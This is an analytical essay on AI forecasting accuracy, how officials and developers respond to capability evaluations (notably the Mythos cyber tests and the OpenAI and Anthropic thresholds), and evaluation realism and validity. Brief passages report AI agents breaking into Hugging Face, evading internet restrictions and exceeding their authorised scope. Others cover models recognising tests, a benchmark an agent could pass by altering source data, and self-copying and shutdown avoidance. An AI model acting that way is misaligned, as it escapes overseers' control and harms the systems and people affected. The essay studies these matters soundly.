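New members can't explain these changes, because FRI compared only people who took both surveys. But 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, which the averages don't show. Nobody will know until 2040 who was right, so for now the change is evidence that participants were persuaded, not that they became better calibrated.

The panel's near-term forecasts can be checked sooner. When the April survey began, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts could still prove accurate, but one more doubling this year would take the horizon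 past six hours.

The experts also gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Together, their two medians imply a doubling about every seven months until the end of 2026 and then about every three years. The medians may not describe what any single expert believes, but someone would need a strong reason to expect such an abrupt slowdown.

Forecasts in an earlier LEAP survey missed by more. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI reports this result in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But one reader pointed out that the set had only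 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few problems, the margin of error from chance is about 24 percentage points either way. The best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but between them they had solved three. The forecast was probably too low, but the difference between the scores predicted for 2026 and 2030 was only about three problems.

The wording of a question can make its answers impossible to score. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. FRI's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), first presented the average answers as probabilities, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A panelist who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid"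 and another who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will could both answer 23%.

An FRI researcher defended the format as a way to reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. But FRI accepted the point about reporting, and now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Critics also complained that the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The FRI researcher replied that people who expected less could still choose it as the closest match. That is reasonable for the choice itself, but the label "slow" may still have influenced what people regarded as normal progress. In its 2026 survey, FRI asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. The answer to that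 question is a probability, although it also depends on a vote.

### Learning, easier questions and trend lines

If people are learning from results, the same people should make smaller errors on new questions of similar difficulty, and their forecasts should stop being consistently too high or too low. No published record meets all of these conditions. The Hypermind contest came closest, with one platform, the same benchmarks and a year of feedback. Its forecasters improved on one of the two benchmarks.

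How much someone can improve depends on where they start. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, work this out for language models that forecast events. Each model gives a first forecast and then three more as it receives more evidence. If a₀ is the probability that it first gives to what actually happened, and no later forecast moves away from the truth, then its average improvement per step, β, has a ceiling:

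β ≤ 0.4(1 − a₀)

A model that starts at 0.5 can improve by up to 0.2 per step, while one that starts at 0.9 can improve by only 0.04, however well it uses the evidence. The same limit applies to people. Superforecasters in LEAP raised their ratings of AI's importance about twice as much as experts did, but they had started lower, so the larger change doesn't show that they responded better to evidence.

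In their main test of seven models on 40 questions, Jenkins and Cardei also found that the choice of question accounted for about 85% of the variation in final accuracy and the choice of model for 0.5%. Human forecasters may differ from one another more than those models do. Still, a difference in accuracy between two years can easily result from a change in the questions.

Benchmark scores also become easier to forecast as they approach the maximum. Once the best MMLU score was 86.4%, nobody could underestimate the next one by more than 13.6 points. Comparing the predicted gain with the actual gain partly corrects for this. In 2021 the forecasters predicted about 13% of the coming year's gain on MATH and 55% of the gain on MMLU. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast predicted 57% of the gain on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, 94% on RE-Bench and 98% on FrontierMath, and was too high on SWE-bench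 Verified. By this measure, the later forecasts were better as a group, but the Cybench miss was about as large as the MMLU miss four years earlier.

Much of the difference may come from who answered. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI progress and expect human-level machines by 2030 are likely to predict fast progress whether or not they have learned from past errors. That helped them in 2025, because progress was fast. Within the survey, though, people who expected human-level machines sooner did about as well as those who expected them later. FRI recruited LEAP's experts differently, and they underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro later the same year, after FRI had published the results of its 2022 tournament.

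A forecaster can also improve by extending the trend in past scores. This is better than guessing, and FRI's tournament suggests that it is hard to beat. But it works only while the trend holds, and UK AISI's estimates for cyber tasks show how quickly the estimated trend can change. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and later models were above both trends. The first rate implies nearly a threefold increase in a year and the second nearly a sixfold one. A forecast based on the November estimate would have been too low within months, in the same field where the 2025 forecasters made their largest benchmark error. Because the trend is fitted to only a few leading models, it is hard to tell whether progress sped up or the first estimate was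 poor.

A better test would compare each person's forecasts with a trend line fixed in advance, and show new results to only some of the forecasters before the next round. LEAP already runs the repeated surveys this would need. The main obstacle is the long wait for enough questions to be answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. Of 111 questions about AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, only 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

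### Forecasts of scores and forecasts of effects

In the survey for 2025, the same people forecast benchmarks better than they forecast revenue and public concern. About 81% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome across the five benchmarks, which is almost perfect calibration, compared with about 65% for revenue and public concern together. Seven outcomes are too few for a firm conclusion, and Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome after publication, which may have changed the percentage for that benchmark. But the difference is consistent with people getting better at forecasting what they can easily observe.

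The forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so they weren't simply too sceptical about AI. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure; the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI notes that people had less good data on real-world effects than on benchmarks, and recommends collecting more.

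The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts' Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. On weapons, many forecasters had doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and they underestimated how much it could help someone with only basic training, which was enough for the higher rating.

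People can also predict a score correctly while thinking that it means little. In a LEAP survey from early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' mark on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. FRI's blog post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on this question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them expected an early win because of how the test works. The test compares AI systems with a human result from 2024, includes many questions about weather, sport and finance where data matter more than judgement, and covers so many systems that one might pass by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and FRI's post mentioned that people disagreed about the milestone's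 significance. But the reasons come from the panelists themselves, and a reader who saw only the predicted date would have misunderstood what they believed.

In the 2022 tournament, too, FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Knowing who predicted benchmarks best therefore wouldn't have shown whose risk estimates to trust.

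Rosenberg and Karger (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, worked with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, even after long discussion. Together, they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

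## How policymakers and developers respond to repeated results

Officials and developers have to decide what to do about evaluation results, which forecasters only have to predict. No published study appears to have tested whether officials' judgement becomes more accurate after they see a series of capability evaluations. The available evidence consists of experiments on how officials respond to other information, surveys of officials before and after ChatGPT's release, and the public record of what governments and companies did after striking results.

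The study closest to this question is *More than Marketing?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in universities, policy and industry. They used benchmarks mainly to reject models. A low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score wasn't enough to make them choose it. Those working on products or policy often built their own tests or used other kinds of assessment. Rejecting models on low scores makes sense when choosing a tool, since a model that fails the simple version of a job will probably fail the real one. In tests for dangerous capabilities, however, a success is more informative than a failure.

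### Experiments with officials

The Good Authority article *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment by Bergan, Amakoh and colleagues that tested whether evidence changes officials' minds. The participants were 232 elected local officials across the United States, including mayors, county commissioners and school board members. Each read strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: focused deterrence (a crime-reduction strategy) and stand-your-ground self-defence laws, which conservatives tend to favour, and cash assistance and rent control, which liberals tend to favour. The strong evidence came from multiple studies with large samples, and the weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdotal report. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

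But the messages differed in content as well as quality. On cash assistance, the strong message drew on scholarly reviews of American programmes, which had found no link between the assistance and people working less. The weak message cited a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Some officials may have responded to the reviews' findings rather than their quality.

*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. These politicians gave less weight to convenience samples, imprecise estimates and correlations, but a majority still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence, and more professionalised politicians were no better at telling the difference. This is a concern for AI policy because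 the evaluation results that reach officials are usually the dramatic ones, and they often come from very few trials.

Officials seem to want evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would personally pay to learn the results of impact evaluations, and updated their beliefs when they learned them. But officials also care who is advising them. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues had think tanks, newspapers and a research institution tell local policymakers about the same low-cost, non-ideological policy. Adoption was 65% higher when the sender shared the policymaker's ideology. In work by the economist Vivalt, policymakers choosing between programmes valued a local expert's recommendation as much as about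 five percentage points of estimated impact, often more than the estimated difference between the programmes.

Only one of the experiments with officials concerned AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Engagement was 34% higher than in the control group among offices sent a story and 28% higher among those sent facts. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

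The experiment measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on links and registered for and attended a webinar, so it shows what attracts their attention but not what they believe afterwards. If a story about one arrest attracts as much attention as a fact sheet, a story about one AI agent breaking into a network may attract as much as a carefully measured success rate from an evaluation.

All of these experiments measure support, attention, adoption or changes of belief, which in the terms used earlier is persuasion rather than calibration. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares people's changes of belief with a correct answer, although it didn't study officials. After seeing an AI succeed or fail at tasks, participants revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. In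 the earlier example, a pass should have taken a reader from 30% to 79%, but someone who reacted like these participants would have stopped at about 56%.

People who react this cautiously have more to gain from repetition, because several results can shift their beliefs as far as one should have. Their caution also protects them when the results share a flaw. Someone who under-reacts to each of three nearly identical tests may end up closer to the truth than someone who applies Bayes' rule as if the tests were independent.

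### Officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked local elected officials the same questions in spring 2022 (524 respondents) and spring 2023 (504 respondents), before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. The share of officials who expected AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

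With samples of this size, chance alone is very unlikely to explain an 18-point rise. But the officials had seen a product, heavy news coverage of it and several rival products, and probably few had read an evaluation. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. The survey also doesn't show whether officials' views became more accurate. In the survey, 52% said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did.

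### From the Mythos results to official action

The clearest recent case of officials citing an evaluation began in April 2026. Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited its release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute published its own results on 13 April (MLex, *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*, 2026).

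The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

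Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The institute cautioned that its simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

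Two days later, ministers wrote to British business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any earlier model it had assessed. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic government-backed security certificate and sign up for official warnings. On 21 April the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited the same evaluation but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

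The ministers wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. The institute's published trend was for the length of cyber task that models could complete, and its February estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. "Substantially" and "incrementally" could give readers quite different views of the same result, although the evaluation offers some support for each, since the institute reported continued improvement on the isolated tasks and significant improvement on the simulated attack. Neither letter mentioned that the simulated attack had no defenders. This omission matters less for the advice itself, which addressed companies with weak defences, but a company with good defences would have needed the information to judge its own risk.

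### What else could explain the response

The letters show that officials used the evaluation, but much of the response began before the institute published it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting and said the bankers were already in town. On 12 April Reuters (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that British regulators were holding urgent talks with banks and the National Cyber Security Centre.

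Anthropic's own claims and its decision to restrict the model therefore explain the first reactions better than the institute's published results do. Private results could also have contributed. The institute belongs to the department that Kendall heads, so ministers could have seen its findings early.

A cyber security bill was already before Parliament, the government was about to publish a national plan, and OpenAI had just expanded its own cyber programme, which Kendall and Jarvis mentioned in their letter. They also acknowledged that they were recommending the same steps as for traditional threats. In May, the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement on frontier AI with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They listed what firms should do and explained in a footnote that they didn't intend to introduce new expectations. The evaluation may have made existing advice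 more urgent without changing it.

The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that Mythos dominated discussions at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings, where most policymakers had expected to focus on the Middle East. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, responded by calling for a rapid evaluation of the threat.

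In the United States, too, much of the official response was to arrange more testing. On 2 June President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, agencies will develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not require this, and its text rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

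Mehta and Williams, in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, trace the order to Mythos but argue that the model changed the administration's overall approach very little. Most major developers had already agreed to pre-release testing with another federal body. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for access, and the White House cancelled its planned signing in May after technology executives objected and Trump worried about slowing American companies. An alarming result put the subject on the agenda, but political and commercial pressures seem to have determined how much changed.

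By 13 June the government had gone much further with two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that an export control directive had barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic staff, from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders can't tell how far an evaluation prompted it.

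### OpenAI's thresholds and its decisions

Developers have committed in writing to act on certain results, so their decisions should be easier to trace. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

The forecasters of 2025 underestimated how soon OpenAI would raise its ratings, and the ratings kept rising. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber security, which its system card describes as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical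 model in cyber security on 1 September and began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

These decisions followed the form of the policy, since a higher rating brought tighter controls. But reaching the highest threshold doesn't necessarily prevent release. OpenAI went from High to Critical in less than seven months, then released the model with restrictions two days after rating it Critical. Whether that was the right response depends on how well the restrictions work, which capability evaluations don't measure.

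A finding about a model's propensities, rather than its capabilities, seems to have led to a stronger response. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI can make a very capable model refuse certain requests, but it's harder to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions.

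Even here, the test results weren't the only plausible reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In July, its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and in September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI paused some training after each incident. By then, the same test results might have worried the company much more than they would have a year earlier.

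### Anthropic's thresholds and its policy

Anthropic's record raises the question of whether developers change their rules as results approach the thresholds. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. A failure to show safety also triggered the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

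This approach becomes harder to apply as models get better at the tests. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated evaluations for autonomous AI research, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model was below the threshold. The threshold had not changed, but Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead of scored tests. None of those surveyed thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

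Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets these thresholds. *Semafor* and the newsletter *Transformer* reported that the new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and safety roadmaps that it would publish.

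The timing fits the suspicion that Anthropic changed the rule because it was about to restrict the company. It also fits a competitive motive, since a pause does more to weaken a company's position when rivals are close behind, whatever the tests show, and both explanations could be true. A few weeks after loosening the rule, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's capabilities. So results were still influencing its decisions, but it had more freedom to choose how to respond.

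In June, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hadn't crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The second conclusion may be a correct reading of a narrow threshold, but outsiders can't easily rule out that the threshold is flexible and Anthropic read it generously.

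A fairer test would compare each decision with the policy in force when training began. If developers often amend a threshold between the start of training and the release, and nearly always in the direction that allows the release, the thresholds do little to constrain releases. Decisions from two companies over about two years are too few to settle this. So far, evaluation results have changed the terms of release more clearly than they have prevented releases.

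### Whether alarming results lose their effect

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that when alarming results have no consequences, later results have less influence. Writing when OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was still recent, he noted that companies increasingly published worrying findings about a new model and released it anyway. Either the findings showed serious danger and the releases were a scandal, or they were only early signs of a trend and the dramatic language was overblown. He thinks evaluators lose credibility in both cases, and sceptics can later point out that evaluators also worried about o1, which did no great harm.

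Even a careful reader can become less worried after repeated alarms without harm. Suppose an official thinks serious harm follows either half of an evaluator's alarms or only 5% of them, and considers the two rates equally likely. Before any alarm, the official expects harm after about 28% of them. If four alarms pass without harm, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%, and the expected rate of harm falls to about 8%. That would be a reasonable inference if nobody had acted on the alarms. If developers had added safeguards after each one, the lack of harm would be little evidence about the evaluator and a bad reason to worry less.

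GPT-2 is the usual historical example. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It presented the delay as a precaution, and used the time to watch for misuse and let outside researchers study the smaller versions. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics considered the warning a false alarm, and the full model looks harmless by today's standards. The case shows how a precaution can look like a failed prediction in hindsight, but it doesn't show whether anyone became less responsive to later warnings.

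Tornado warnings provide better data on false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that the actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people said they would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would.

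The two studies measured different things, since what people say they do in a survey may differ from what they do in a storm. Neither study's setting closely resembles AI policy. A tornado warning is clearly false if no tornado comes within the hour, but an evaluation that finds a dangerous capability can be correct even if nobody ever uses that capability to cause harm. People can therefore more easily mistake a correct evaluation for a false alarm.

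The reply to Leicht is that repetition also makes people familiar with a subject and better prepared to act. The AI Security Institute had tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, so it could show within a week of Mythos Preview's announcement how far the model exceeded earlier ones, and ministers could cite a trend as well as a single result. Officials still treated Mythos as urgent after three years of rising scores. This is some evidence that repetition doesn't generally dull their response, although Anthropic had also restricted the model, which may have added to the urgency, and Leicht's argument is about alarms that nobody acts on.

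Familiarity with a risk is hard to distinguish from complacency about it. On 22 April, nine days after the institute published its results, a group convened by the Bank of England met to discuss frontier AI and declared the financial sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group may well have been right, since banks have dealt with cyber attacks for years. But people who had heard many warnings and no longer found them alarming could have said the same thing. A record of how quickly banks fixed known vulnerabilities before and after April would be much better evidence of readiness.

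### Who gains from an alarming result

Some people who publicise results have a stake in how others interpret them. Leicht points out that a frightening capability is also an impressive one, so developers can benefit from warnings about their own products. Developers also decide which outside groups get access and which findings to feature in a system card. Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system was both a warning and a good advertisement. The claim may still be true, and the institute's tests gave some independent support to the general picture, but a developer's stake in such claims is a reason to want them tested independently.

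Evaluators have interests too. Leicht notes that dramatic findings bring them attention, and that some of their funders also pay for organisations that lobby for more evaluations. Opponents of regulation can be just as selective with evidence. The tobacco industry used inconclusive studies for decades to argue that governments should wait, and an AI company could make the same argument from the uncertainty in any evaluation.

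The same result often supports both sides, so nobody has to hide anything. Leicht compares this to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. People who were already worried about Mythos could stress that it took over a network by itself, while others could stress that the institute had told it to and that nobody was defending the network. More results of the same kind won't settle that disagreement, because it is about the test conditions.

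### Evidence that officials can act on

Officials who wait for conclusive evidence may act too late, and those who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls this the evidence dilemma. It describes the evidence as robust for some risks, including cyber security vulnerabilities, but limited to modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others. The case for evidence-based AI policy is that governments can do more about the dilemma than choose when to act. They can require developers to disclose more, protect outside researchers, and monitor what happens after release.

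*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. By that standard, the Mythos results are incomplete because they compare the model with earlier models but not with a competent criminal who already has ordinary hacking tools.

Another proposal is to agree on the response before the result arrives. Two officials may disagree about when a model will be able to attack a defended network, but still agree on what the government should do if one can. Agreeing in advance would also address Leicht's complaint about inaction. He wants evaluations to lead to a visible recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits, and to state clearly whether the finding concerns the current model or the direction of progress. Such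 agreements are weak when one party can change them alone, as Anthropic's rewritten policy shows.

According to Wei, when RAND researchers design an evaluation, they ask whether demonstrating the capability would lead policymakers to pay attention and act. They may therefore test a capability that isn't the most worrying in isolation, if it relates to an existing priority or to a tool such as export controls. This makes the result more likely to be used. But if evaluators mostly test what will prompt action, officials will see an unrepresentative sample of what AI systems can and can't do, and their overall view of AI could become less accurate even though every result is correct. Publishing the reasons for choosing each test, and the tests that models failed, would reduce this problem.

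Wei also describes a trade-off between cost and realism. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest and least realistic, followed by open-ended questions and then long, multi-step tasks. Controlled studies of how much an AI system helps people do something harmful are the most expensive and most realistic. After Mythos, the AI Security Institute announced that it would build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, partly because undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Scores will probably fall when the institute switches to the harder networks, even if the models are still improving.

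## What makes an evaluation realistic

Realism and difficulty are separate qualities of an evaluation, though some changes, such as adding active defenders to a simulated network, increase both. Difficulty is how likely a system is to fail. An evaluator can make a coding test harder but less realistic by hiding the error messages, or easier but more realistic by giving the agent the documentation that programmers normally have.

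A realistic test has to resemble actual use only in the respects that affect the result. A simulated office, for example, probably needs out-of-date files and colleagues who are slow to answer questions, because these can affect whether an agent finishes the job. Evaluators often don't know beforehand which details matter, so any claim that a test is realistic is partly a guess.

### Realism and validity

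Validity is whether a result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) describes five kinds of validity for policymakers to check, two of which are easy to confuse with realism. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it names, and external validity is whether its results hold in other settings.

GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score best supports the claim that a system can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised scientific knowledge in general, since GPQA has no sections on medicine or engineering, and very little to a claim about general reasoning. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test, since the questions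 and the score are the same in all three cases.

Even a realistic task can have poor construct validity if the scoring misses what matters. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. In one, the agent has to write a script that uploads a table of users to a storage service. Six tests check such things as whether the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original table, so an agent could upload invented users and still pass. Hua and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could alter the source data in its finished work and pass every test.

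An unrealistic test can have good construct validity. A page of sums resembles hardly anyone's job but can measure arithmetic well. Realism is more closely related to external validity but doesn't guarantee it. An agent's results on a perfect copy of one bank's computer systems may be a poor guide to how it would do at another bank.

### Brunswik's representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave the best-known argument for realistic tests. Psychologists try to study a representative sample of people so that their results apply to people in general. Brunswik thought they should sample situations in the same way, which he called representative design. In a study of how people judge size, published in 1944, he had a student interrupted at intervals during her daily life and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. A conventional experiment would have shown her a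 few objects in a laboratory, at distances chosen by the experimenter.

An evaluator of AI systems who followed Brunswik would first define the use of interest, such as the requests a company's staff send to a coding agent, and then draw tasks from it at random. Benchmark designers more often choose tasks that are easy to describe and score. Each of these tasks may be realistic, but together they are a sample of what is convenient to test.

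Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity" to mean how well a cue predicts something else, although many people now use it to mean resemblance to the real world. In Brunswik's sense, a banana's colour has high ecological validity as a cue to its ripeness. An evaluation score is also a cue, and finding out how well it predicts performance in use requires studies of outcomes.

### Task realism and environment realism

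*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model might recognise that it is being tested. The task may be unlike anything people ask of it in actual use, or the environment may look artificial. The same distinction is useful for capability evaluations. An evaluation has task realism if the work occurs in actual use, and environment realism if the tools, users and responses look and behave as they do in actual use.

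To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, Souly and colleagues took records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a model summarise the task in each record, then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. They had built this environment by inspecting the requests Claude Code sends and copying its tools and context management. Any remaining difference from the original records therefore came mainly from the environment.

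*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) recommends that simulated tools match the formats and syntax of popular platforms such as GitHub, partly because this reduces errors. An agent that fails because a simulated tool returns an unfamiliar format might have succeeded with the real tool.

Three cases show how well the distinction works.

Simplifying an evaluation's environment can also change its task. Suppose an evaluator takes a real bug report and reproduces the bug in a small repository written for the test. In the original project, most of the work may have been finding the faulty line among thousands of files, but in the small repository the agent can read everything in a minute. The realism of the task and the realism of the environment can be judged separately only if a skilled person would have to do much the same work in the test environment as in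 the original one.

When a student types an exam question into a chatbot, the conversation looks like a test, but the task and the environment are completely realistic because this is actual use. An evaluator who removed everything that looked like a test question from a sample of conversations would make the sample less realistic. But a benchmark made up entirely of exam questions would be unrepresentative unless people used the chatbot for nothing else.

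The hardest case is a catastrophe that has never occurred, such as an attacker forging shutdown orders to an AI agent that controls a power grid. An evaluator can copy the control software closely but has no real cases to compare the task with. Souly and colleagues think it may be impossible to stop a model from suspecting a test, since people probably don't yet use models for such high-stakes work. They argue that the test could still be informative, because the same task would make the model equally suspicious in actual use. This argument holds only if the task alone causes the suspicion. If a badly simulated control panel adds to it, the model may behave differently on a real grid.

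For a catastrophe like this, task realism has to mean that the events would unfold roughly this way if they happened. Engineers can check parts of that claim, such as whether the alarms would sound in that order, but nobody can check it against a record of past cases.

### How much human work benchmarks cover

Researchers can measure task realism across many tests by comparing the tasks with a list of the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) does this for 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. Its list comes from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and work activities, and is arranged as two trees. The tree of work domains starts with 23 job families, such as management and law, and the tree of skills ends in 41 detailed activities, such as getting information.

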